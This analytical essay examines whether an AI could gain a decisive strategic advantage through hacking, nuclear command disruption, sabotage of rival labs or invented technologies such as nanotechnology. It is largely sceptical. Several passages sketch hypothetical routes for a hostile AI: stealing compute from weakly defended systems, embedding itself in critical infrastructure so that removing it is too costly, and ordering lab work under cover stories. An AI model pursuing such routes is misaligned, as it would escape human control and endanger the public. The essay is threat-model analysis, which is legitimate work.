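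AI should help most with speed. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar network and compromise it in under a day could prepare carefully and still be quick. It might also gain some control by supervising thousands of operations individually, which no intelligence agency has enough staff to do. The tension between intensity and control is harder to remove, because each additional system behaves in its own unexpected ways and each intrusion gives someone another chance to notice.

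Models have also performed much less impressively so far in tests of staying hidden. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. AISI has not yet published a test of these models against a security team that fights back. An actor preparing to disable a whole country would need to stay hidden in many places throughout its preparations, whereas a thief often needs only a short period of secrecy.

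### When both sides have better tools

AI helps people find security flaws, whether to repair or exploit them. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC describe ways for defenders to use AI, including making systems harder to attack, detecting intrusions and automating the response. Whether attackers or defenders gain overall depends on what happens as both sides expand all of their activities.

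*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, as the two sides invest more, the advantage goes to the attacker at first and to the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the result might apply to AI systems that in effect provide more of an existing ability, such as a large number of programs that find software flaws.

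A toy calculation shows the reason in the case of software. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can get in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, and the chance of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
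|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When neither side finds many flaws, the attacker usually has nothing to use. Better tools help the attacker at first, because it needs only one flaw and the defender still misses many. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker could use. The numbers are invented, but the rise and fall in the attacker's advantage does not depend on there being exactly 20 flaws.

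This helps defenders only if their tools keep up with the attacker's, and an actor with a decisive advantage would presumably have much better tools than its rivals. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender finds 50%, the attack fails about once in a million attempts. However, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts freely downloadable models currently only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That estimate may not hold, because the closed models in the comparison predate the large jumps in capability of April 2026.

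Defenders also have to install their repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems often go unpatched for years or decades, because their operators cannot interrupt them or the software's maker has gone out of business. If both sides in the toy calculation find every flaw, but each repair has a 5% chance of never being installed, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting in, however good the defender's AI is. New software also brings new flaws, so both sides have to keep searching.

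Security will likely become very uneven. The NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. A modern browser that updates itself could become hard to attack while an old water plant remains vulnerable. An AI could then steal money and computing power for a long time, because it could choose the weakest targets. The unevenness would help it much less against a government's most important systems, because it couldn't substitute easier targets for those.

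### Nuclear command systems

Hacking would come much closer to being decisive if a cyberattack could reliably stop every nuclear power from retaliating. Hendrycks and colleagues claim less than this for cyberweapons. To block retaliation, an attacker would have to keep leaders from recognising the attack, keep their orders from getting through, or keep the weapons from working, and do so in every hostile nuclear state.

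Command systems are unusual targets for hackers because states keep the most important parts off the public internet and some of the equipment is very old. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one nuclear communications system until 2019. Governments also design these systems to keep working after bombs have destroyed part of them, so they build in several independent ways of sending an order.

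In October 2010, an equipment fault left controllers at a base in Wyoming without normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, but American officials said the military could still have launched them from an aircraft. Each of Britain's missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with orders to follow if an attack destroys the government, and the crew can fire without receiving a code from outside. A hacker who cut off all communication from London might therefore lead a submarine commander to open the letter.

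Backups make complete success much less likely than success against any one system. If an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each of 100 independent systems, it has only a 37% chance of disabling them all. But real systems may not be independent. If they share a component with a hidden flaw, they might all fail together, so the attacker's odds could be much better. AI would make it easier to look for a shared flaw, but it would not give the attacker a copy of a secret foreign system to examine, or a way to rehearse against the real one without risking discovery.

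Gartzke and Lindsay described a further danger in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A state can show its nuclear weapons to an enemy to prevent a war, but it has to hide its ability to disable the enemy's weapons. In a crisis, the attacker may then feel safe enough to press its demands, while the victim may refuse to back down because it wrongly believes that its deterrent still works. The result can be a nuclear war that neither side would have started if both had known about the hidden capability.

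If an attack on nuclear command systems only partly worked, some missiles would still be launched. Hacking these systems would therefore more plausibly give an attacker what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage than a decisive one. Starting a nuclear war by interfering with them is probably easier than preventing one side from fighting it.

### Holding rivals back

Under Pimpale's test, an actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage by holding back its rivals' technology, which is easier than disarming every nuclear power. Hacking seems particularly well suited to sabotaging AI projects because they run on computers, and Hendrycks and colleagues already expect governments to try this.

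Sabotage would be decisive only if it reached every serious rival and continued for as long as the leader needed. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke and went on enriching uranium. An AI company that discovered an intruder could likewise disconnect its computers, restore its work from trusted backups and resume with better defences. It would lose time, but the attacker would need a new way in. A government might also respond to attacks on its companies with bombs or sanctions, which skill at hacking would not prevent.

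But delay could be very valuable to an actor whose own AI was improving quickly. If that actor set each rival back by six months and used the time to develop better tools for the next attack, its lead could grow with every round. Hacking would then protect an advantage that came from something else, such as faster AI research or new weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how an American government project might turn advanced AI into a decisive strategic advantage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as a likely result of superintelligence, so their decision to leave this question open does not reflect doubt about AI's power.

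A hacker might also gain lasting power by making its removal too disruptive. Victims can usually get rid of an intruder if they are willing to shut down everything it might have touched. That is reasonable for an office network, but shutting down all of a country's banks, hospitals and power stations at once would do great harm. An AI that was present in enough of them could make demands even after people discovered it, so long as they believed it would do worse damage if they tried to remove it. This form of control needs no army and survives exposure, which answers part of Gartzke's objection about threats. However, the people under its control would be working hard to escape, and could rebuild their systems one at a time.

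## How much could a superintelligence invent without experiments?

In a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2006, an AI gets from protein folding to molecular nanotechnology in about a week without a laboratory of its own. Yudkowsky (2013) retold the story in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and mentioned that some makers of custom proteins promised delivery in 72 hours. At that speed, the AI could receive two orders in a week, one after the other. It would have to learn nearly everything else by thinking and running simulations.

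A rough formula for the length of a research project shows how demanding this is:

T = n(d + e)

When rounds of experiments have to follow one another, the total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time each takes, including the thinking between rounds. A project with 100 rounds, each needing a week of thought and three days in the laboratory, takes 1,000 days. An AI that thought instantly would still need 300 days. To finish in a week, it would have to succeed in two rounds. Running many experiments side by side helps only if it reduces the number of rounds.

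The one-week story therefore depends more on the AI needing few rounds of experiments than on how fast it thinks. The number of rounds matters much less in Bostrom's takeover plan and the story of Sable, because both allow a long period of secret preparation.

### Learning a lot from a little

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans play the superintelligence. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one binary digit per second. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 digits, or about a month and a half, and resumes ten years later. Scientists realise the digits encode successive pictures of another universe, and after three pictures they have a good theory of how its objects move. The senders are slow and rather dim aliens, whom humanity eventually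 tricks into making molecular machines, much as Yudkowsky's AI does in his 2006 account. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans in the three days since the aliens began trying to communicate.

The mathematics behind the story is sound. Each binary digit can at most halve the probability of the remaining explanations, so a few million digits could in principle single out one explanation from an enormous number. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of this limit. He concludes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

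Titotal replied that three frames would not be enough to deduce general relativity, or even Newton's theory of gravity. He and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems, because Yudkowsky said only that the AI would think of general relativity, perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. But an inventor has to pick the right hypothesis, because a machine built on the wrong one won't work, and choosing between hypotheses usually takes more data.

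The story also assumes a great deal of thinking time. Fitting half a billion years into three days requires thinking roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. That is 60,000 times the speed advantage Yudkowsky assumed for his AI in 2006.

In any case, an AI with internet access could look up general relativity and everything else that scientists have published, and they may have missed a lot in it. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. An AI that had read and compared all the published research might have realised this much sooner. It would still have needed laboratory work to turn the idea into a reliable tool, so the time saved would mostly have been the years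 before anyone tried to edit genes with CRISPR.

An AI could also choose designs because they are easy to predict. Engineers can build parts stiff enough, large enough and slow enough that no chemical bonds break while they move, so that mechanical simulations needing fairly little computing are enough to predict their behaviour. A designer can also leave a wide safety margin, as when someone who cannot test an aeroplane gives it a much bigger engine than it probably needs. Similarly, in computer security, attackers have defeated mathematically strong codes by timing how long a machine takes to use them, which avoids the hard calculation. So a goal may be reachable even if one calculation is provably too hard.

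In Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, choosing large, slow parts would give up some of the advantage, because his factories are so productive thanks to their small, fast parts. Building even a sturdy machine also means making and breaking bonds, which is the part that simulations using little computing power model least accurately.

### What accurate simulation costs

The equation that governs chemistry has been known for nearly a century, but solving it exactly is infeasible for almost anything of practical interest. Every electron affects every other, so a complete description must cover every combination of their positions. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. On a grid with only ten points in each direction, describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

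Chemists therefore use approximations, which trade accuracy for speed. The cost of some popular ones grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A standard method for highly accurate work on molecules grows with the seventh power, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation 2⁷ = 128 times as long. Suppose that either kind of calculation takes an hour for ten atoms:

| Atoms | Cost grows with the cube | Cost grows with the seventh power |
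|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 1,000 | 114 years | 11 billion years |

More computing power helps little with the method whose computing time rises more steeply with the number of atoms. A computer a million times as powerful could handle 72 atoms in an hour instead of 10.

Simulating motion requires further computation, because a detailed simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. For a protein that takes a millisecond to fold, that means calculating a trillion steps.

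Designing a machine may take less computation than these figures suggest, because nobody has to simulate all of it at the highest accuracy. An engineer can simulate the few reacting atoms accurately and the rest more roughly. Chemists have also made the accurate methods much faster for many large molecules by neglecting interactions between distant electrons. More recently, they have trained neural networks to approximate the results of slow calculations with a tiny fraction of the computation. One such network, trained on crystals, also performed well on liquids and gases that were not in its training data. A superintelligence would presumably find better shortcuts, and quantum computers might eventually make some of the calculations easier.

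It is hard to know when to trust an approximation. For example, the band gap is the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines properties such as the colour of an LED. In a well-known test, one of the more accurate methods in practical use, whose computing time grows with the fourth power of the system's size, still missed the band gap of diamond by about 8%, even though diamond is one of the simplest crystals. Researchers know the size of the error because somebody had measured the real value. For a kind of reaction that nobody has carried out, an AI could compare its approximations with each other, but they might all be wrong in the same direction.

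The claim that a superintelligence would solve this by reasoning depends on two assumptions: that a good enough mathematical shortcut exists, and that existing data are enough to recognise it. Nobody has shown that these assumptions are false, but people who make the claim usually offer little evidence beyond the fact that clever people have found shortcuts before, and those people also did a great deal of measurement.

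An AI with imperfect predictions would be much more likely to succeed if its plan allowed for a few trials. Suppose the plan requires five successive inventions, and each design has an 80% chance of working. If every design has to work the first time, the plan has a 33% chance of success. With up to three attempts at each invention, the chance rises to 96%, and at three days per attempt the work takes 15 to 45 days. This assumes that a second design is no more likely to fail than the first, but an AI that lacked some crucial fact might keep failing for the same reason. A patient AI would therefore probably experiment, which would give people more time and more opportunities to notice it.

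### What else holds an intelligent inventor back

Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from the technology. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He still thinks that it is a mistake to expect such a system to transform the world in seconds or days, and lists five things that would limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

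- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow and chemicals react only so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict well.
- People stand in the way, through laws, habits and slow institutions.
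- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

According to Amodei, growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials can take years. Biological data are also poor, because thousands of other processes occur alongside the one a biologist wants to isolate.

Chaos severely limits forecasting. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend it by only ten days. An AI could not predict where the wind would carry each of its airborne machines, or how each government would respond to a new disease. But it might not need such predictions. Bacteria spread around the world without making any, and a machine that reacts to its surroundings needs fewer than one that follows a fixed plan.

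Ignorance of the particular case is harder to avoid. Someone who knows all the laws of physics cannot predict exactly how a block of silicon will behave without knowing its temperature and impurities. The same is true of a mixture that a hired stranger has prepared in a laboratory the AI has never seen.

Hacking is the least limited by slow experiments, because a failed attempt on a computer may take only a second and the attacker can often practice on its own copy of the software. Biotechnology experiments take longer because living things need time to grow. The nanotechnology in the accounts has the least data behind it, because almost nobody has done the relevant chemistry.

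A hostile AI could also ignore some of the constraints on human researchers, such as the need for approval before a clinical trial. But it would have to work in secret, which would slow its research in other ways. It would have to invent cover stories, and it could not openly ask a specialist why an experiment failed.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have been made years earlier. He also expects AI to loosen some limits over time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. These are the guesses of one informed person whose company sells AI. Even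 tenfold progress would fall far short of the fast accounts, since fitting ten years of research into a week would take a speed-up of about 520 times.

Yudkowsky had considered similar limits in 2013. His main answer was that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If instruments were the bottleneck, he argued, laboratories would run them overnight, as particle accelerators and large telescopes do. But experiments may still be running in a closed laboratory. Researchers often go home because they are waiting for cultures to grow in the incubator.

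He then acknowledged, against his own side, that fast minds waiting for slow instruments would try to build better ones, which takes much longer than rewriting software. He compared the delay to the small share of neutrons that emerge late in a nuclear reactor and keep the reaction slow enough to control. But he replied that an AI might escape the delay if it could solve protein structure prediction by thought alone, in which case he expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon.

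### Protein structure as a test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had spent more than 50 years trying to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 performed in a 2020 blind test, which used structures that experimenters had recently determined but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

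AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from examples instead of simulating the physics of folding, which Jumper and colleagues call computationally intractable even for proteins of moderate size. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch each other in the folded shape. So the people who said that nobody could simulate protein folding accurately may have been right, but AlphaFold did not need an accurate simulation.

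The workaround required an enormous number of experiments. By 2021 biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, according to Jumper and colleagues, and a single structure can take months or years. At six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives a lower count of just over 55,000 distinct proteins, with more than 180,000 structures between them. Both counts are a tiny share of the almost 220 million sequences then on record. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, the work is slow because researchers have to produce enough of a protein, purify it and find conditions that suit the measurement, and any of these steps can fail.

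AlphaFold also left much unsolved. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions directly with X-ray measurements. Many matched very closely. But among the amino acids AlphaFold placed with moderate or high confidence, 20% had side chains (the parts that stick out from the backbone) in a different position from the published structure, and at least 7% clearly contradicted the measurements. When experimenters crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. Even where AlphaFold was most confident, about 10% of amino acids were more than two ångströms out of place.

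The predictions also left out other molecules that attach to a protein, and only partly accounted for the many proteins that switch between several shapes. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does predict how proteins fit together with many other molecules, so part of this criticism is out of date. But the designer of a machine made of proteins would also have to know how fast the parts move, what they stick to by accident, and whether they keep working for long enough in the beaker.

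Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and checking important details by experiment. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, experimenters also now use the predictions to interpret X-ray data that they previously could not interpret.

Both sides can find support in this history. Yudkowsky was right that computers could solve the problem without being planet-sized, and a superintelligence could probably extract more from the same data than AlphaFold, which is a narrow program. His AI could also have used the data for free, since biologists had already published them. But the solution came from decades of laboratory work, so it is a poor guide to diamond machinery, for which no comparable data exist.

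Predicting protein structure looks less like a gateway to molecular nanotechnology than it did in 2013. AlphaFold could predict many structures accurately by 2020, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This suggests that predicting shapes was one of the easier steps, though it does not refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about what a superintelligence would do after that step.

Evolution gives some reason to expect that computational protein design will keep improving. Changing one amino acid usually alters a protein only slightly, and if it didn't, natural selection could never have improved proteins by small steps. A designer can exploit the same regularity. But natural selection tested every variant in a living organism, so its success is weak evidence that proteins can be designed without tests.

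### Faster experiments

An AI that cannot avoid experiments may still be able to run them faster. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes several early attempts. Coscientist connected the language model GPT-4 to literature search, programming tools and laboratory equipment. ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools, and the system planned and carried out some syntheses within a procedure that experts had designed. The survey concludes that such systems can automate parts of the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing, on equipment with a limited range of functions.

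Robots were doing similar work before language models were involved. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists many examples, including a mobile robot that Burger and colleagues built to operate the instruments in an ordinary chemistry laboratory. In 2020 it performed 688 experiments in eight days, with software choosing each new batch from earlier results. Choosing experiments this way can reduce the number of rounds needed, because each batch tests what the previous ones left most uncertain. However, the robot was searching for the best mixture of known ingredients, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of chemistry.

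In work from 2026, language models make more of the decisions. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a system in which one AI component tracks the state of the laboratory, another turns goals into actions that must pass safety checks, and a third changes the plan when something goes wrong. After each experiment, a fourth component records what worked as a reusable skill, so later experiments need not repeat the same mistakes. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, who used a laboratory driven by GPT-5 to optimise the cost and yield of making proteins outside living cells. Making proteins this way is close to the service that Yudkowsky's AI orders by email.

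There does not yet seem to be a reliable general figure for how much automation has shortened research, and the answer must vary a great deal. A laboratory that operates for 40 hours a week could run about four times as long by operating for all 168. Automation can also speed up preparation, measurement and the choice of what to try next, but chemical reactions and cell growth take as long as before. If a three-day round consists of a day of preparation, a day of waiting and a day of analysis, making the preparation and analysis instant would cut it to one day. A project of 100 such rounds would take 100 days instead of 300, even if the AI were no better than people at deciding what to test. If the AI also needed only a fifth as many rounds, the project would take 20 days.

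That is close to the pace of the fast accounts, but it requires a laboratory that already has the right equipment. Today's automated laboratories mostly handle liquids, powders and cells. None can place molecules on a diamond surface a million times a second. Somebody would have to design, build and debug instruments that could do this before the fast rounds could begin. An AI that used an existing laboratory would also leave the laboratory's owners a record of every experiment it ran.

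## Why are such technologies hard to describe before they exist?

Nobody can completely describe a machine that depends on experiments nobody has run. Ngo's simpler explanation for the missing detail in the takeover accounts is that the technologies do not exist yet. But people have given good descriptions of some things before they existed, and there are at least five separate reasons why these technologies are harder to describe. The reasons concern either limits on what anyone can know or limits on what a sensible author would publish.

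### Describing an invention is much of the work

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories that claim to foresee the course of history from scientific laws. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict history scientifically. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains Popper's argument using the internet as an example. If somebody in 1957 had known exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

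A complete description of Drexler's molecular factory would include every reaction, the tools that carry it out, and a way to correct mistakes. Anyone who could write it would already have done much of the inventing. A critic who requires such a description before taking the technology seriously is therefore asking for most of it to be invented first.

Popper's argument applies only to new knowledge, and describing a future technology in outline may require little of it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make one. H. G. Wells did something similar in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities. He was right that atoms might supply the energy for a terrible weapon, but he got most of the details wrong. His bombs go on exploding for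 days, and the airmen throw them out by hand.

Conditional predictions about such technologies are also still possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen, and thought that science mostly makes the conditional kind. Freitas, for example, could calculate how much heat self-copying machines would release if they consumed the biosphere, without knowing how to build them.

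Mises Wire makes the more fundamental criticism that Popper's logic shows nobody can now state a discovery that nobody has made, but doesn't show that any discoveries remain. If a professor tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know, that reason is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Mises Wire accepts that past surprises make further ones likely. That evidence is historical, though, and doesn't show whether any remaining discovery would let its owner rule the world.

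### A designer who is smarter than the writer

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The rejection letter from his editor, John Campbell, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, but still has to come up with the character's ideas without being a genius.

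*Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, is the combination of being less sure what a more intelligent agent will do and more sure how things will turn out. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. Its programmers could not always predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

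You can sometimes predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5%. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your probabilities leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning.

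Knowing which player made a move also helps you judge it when it looks terrible. It probably is terrible if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue did, you have probably missed something. A reader can't judge a strange takeover plan this way, because its author is a human guessing at what a superintelligence would do.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. Some predictions could still succeed under this claim. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. People may likewise foresee some of a superintelligence's actions, such as acquiring energy and computers, because almost any plan would require them.

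Yudkowsky has long held that a smarter mind might also win in a way we would not recognise as winning even if we were shown it beforehand. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he wrote much of, calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. The usual example, given in *strong uncontainability*, is an air conditioner. Somebody from the tenth century guessing how people of the twentieth century cool their houses might suggest building somewhere colder, or sending a stream through the living room. But an air conditioner depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. It heats a fluid by compressing it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then cools the fluid by letting it expand. A tenth-century builder who received the exact blueprint would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

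A new technology can be unrecognisable to one expert even when other experts of the same time understand it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but a nuclear bomb does not work like the explosives he knew. The physicists who built it did understand it.

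The air conditioner example shows that human imagination is a poor guide to what physics allows, but it probably exaggerates our present ignorance. Tenth-century builders had no theory of heat, whereas physicists now know the laws that govern ordinary matter very well. A superintelligence might still surprise us, without using any unknown laws, by combining known ones in ways too complicated for us to calculate. In that case, specialists could test parts of its design and might slowly come to understand the rest.

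Unpredictability also depends on the task. Arbital notes that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. An AI might also be hard to predict because it searches among options people seldom consider, and still be worse than people at achieving its goals.

People cannot list a more intelligent AI's actions in advance, but they can still reason about its aims and what it would need. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. Even without knowing what the machine was for, engineers could recognise that its superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently and that its pipes were made of hard metal to keep their shape.

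### Defences that nobody has built yet

A weapon's effect depends on the defences it meets. Sotala makes this point about biological warfare, where the ability an attacker would need to cause a major disaster depends on how well the world can defend itself. To say whether a pathogen would be decisive, an author would therefore have to describe both the pathogen and the masks, vaccines, air filters and early-warning systems in place when someone released it.

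Even a perfect description of the machine gun in 1880 would not have been enough to predict whether it would help conquer a country or produce a stalemate. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns, modern rifles and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about fifty of its own. On the Western Front in the First World War, both sides had machine guns, trenches and barbed wire, and for most of the war neither could advance far.

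New knowledge can help defenders as well as attackers, and forecasters often leave that out. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow resources. Malthus could not have known how much people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Forecasters may make the same mistake when they assume that today's hospitals would be treating an AI-engineered disease, particularly if AI systems that design vaccines arrive at the same time as the one that designs the disease.

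Publishing an account can also change the defences against what it describes. McDonough points out that by publishing his theory of how capitalism would collapse, Karl Marx gave capitalists a chance to correct its weaknesses. A detailed story about an AI that emails orders to protein laboratories might likewise lead those laboratories to check their customers more carefully. The better the story works as a warning, the less likely it is to come true as written, so its author may later look foolish even though the warning helped.

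For these reasons, no list of decisive weapons can be permanent. An author can still say which defences a weapon would defeat, or compare weapons with existing defences. In some cases the future defence matters less because only the attacker could build it, as with Drexler's active shield against hostile replicators.

### Details that authors keep back

Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the danger that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. An author who worked out how to build a new weapon would therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

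Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of one bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to explain it. McPhee published the remark in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974), and according to Nielsen, Taylor's comments in that book prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the nuclear material was too hard to get. Although Taylor withheld the design, it was useful to learn from an expert that a simple one existed.

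Researchers sometimes disclose dangers publicly. Biologists who had worked towards mirror-image life later explained its dangers in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work, evidently because they thought a public warning would do more good than harm. In computer security, researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details after the maker has repaired it, so the secrecy may last only a few months.

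Readers cannot tell whether an author who leaves out the details is being discreet or has none to give. People had some reason to believe Taylor, because he had designed bombs that worked. No writer on this subject has a comparable record, because nobody has designed a machine that took over the world.

Discretion explains some gaps much better than others. It could easily account for missing details about pathogens or software flaws, where specialists do know dangerous things. It explains very little about the gaps in the nanotechnology stories. Drexler published his designs at length, and critics such as Jones complained that nobody knew how to make the first machine, not that somebody was hiding the answer. When details are missing because of discretion, the information exists and somebody can check it. A government could ask a few trusted specialists to examine a claim in secret and report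 whether they believed it, though everyone else would have to trust the specialists.

### Ten steps at 80%

Adding detail to a story often makes it more persuasive but cannot make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, although the suspension occurs whenever both events do. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine.

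Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that the whole story comes true is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

A story with ten steps, each quite likely at 80%, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Adding ten more such steps lowers the chance to about 1%. Even if each step is 95% likely, a ten-step story has only about a 60% chance.

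Critics can misuse this calculation by dividing any plan into many steps and presenting an 80% chance for each as generous. In 1961 a sceptic could have listed ten things that had to go right before anybody walked on the Moon and, at 80% each, given the project an 11% chance. One success does not prove the estimate wrong, but it would have ignored the engineers' ability to change the plan when something failed. It would also have ignored that an organisation that solves the first few problems is probably good at solving problems, so its chances on later steps should rise. If the first step has an 80% chance and success there raises each of the other nine to 95%, the total is about 50%.

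An AI could also change its plan if a step failed. If each of the ten steps had an 80% chance of working and an independent backup that was just as likely to work, the chance of getting past any one step would be 96%, and of getting past all ten about 66%. A written story cannot easily include this flexibility, because the author has to choose one event at each point. Nearly any detailed story about the future will therefore be less likely than the outcome it illustrates.

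This is a good reason not to treat a vivid account as a forecast. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, complains that writing about it sometimes confuses fiction that works as a narrative with fact. But removing the details does not make a plan more likely to work, and it takes away what a critic could check. Titotal could examine the scenario in *AGI Ruin* because Yudkowsky named diamond-like machines. If he had said only that a superintelligence would think of something, chemists would have had no specific claim to evaluate.

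### Can anyone test an account without a plan?

These difficulties give authors good reasons to be vague, but vague claims may be impossible to disprove. A defender might give up on nanotechnology after hearing from chemists, and on pathogens after hearing from epidemiologists, yet still believe in some technology that nobody has named. Popper made a similar complaint about Marxists. As McDonough explains, Marx expected the revolution to begin in the most advanced capitalist country. When it began in Russia instead, some Marxists kept the theory and credited Lenin's unique genius.

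Part of the problem is that ruling out examples one at a time cannot refute the claim that some such technology is possible. But the same is true of many sensible beliefs. If a doctor believes that some drug would cure a particular cancer, a thousand failed drugs would not refute that belief, and nobody thinks this makes the search unreasonable. The doctor can, however, point to drugs that have cured other cancers.

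Nielsen suspects that some cheap, easily made technology could end humanity, while an acquaintance he respects thinks this extremely unlikely. After a detailed exchange of emails, neither could prove his view, because the question was too far from existing evidence. Nielsen thinks they will find out who was right when a superintelligence arrives. A dispute about a decisive strategic advantage would be even harder to settle, because control is harder to achieve than destruction.

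The lack of a test today does not mean that one will never be possible. Nielsen compares this to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Better models and many more observations eventually produced a consensus. Nielsen thinks superintelligence poses an extra obstacle, a "wildcard" that the climate does not have, because it might do something decisive that nobody could predict.

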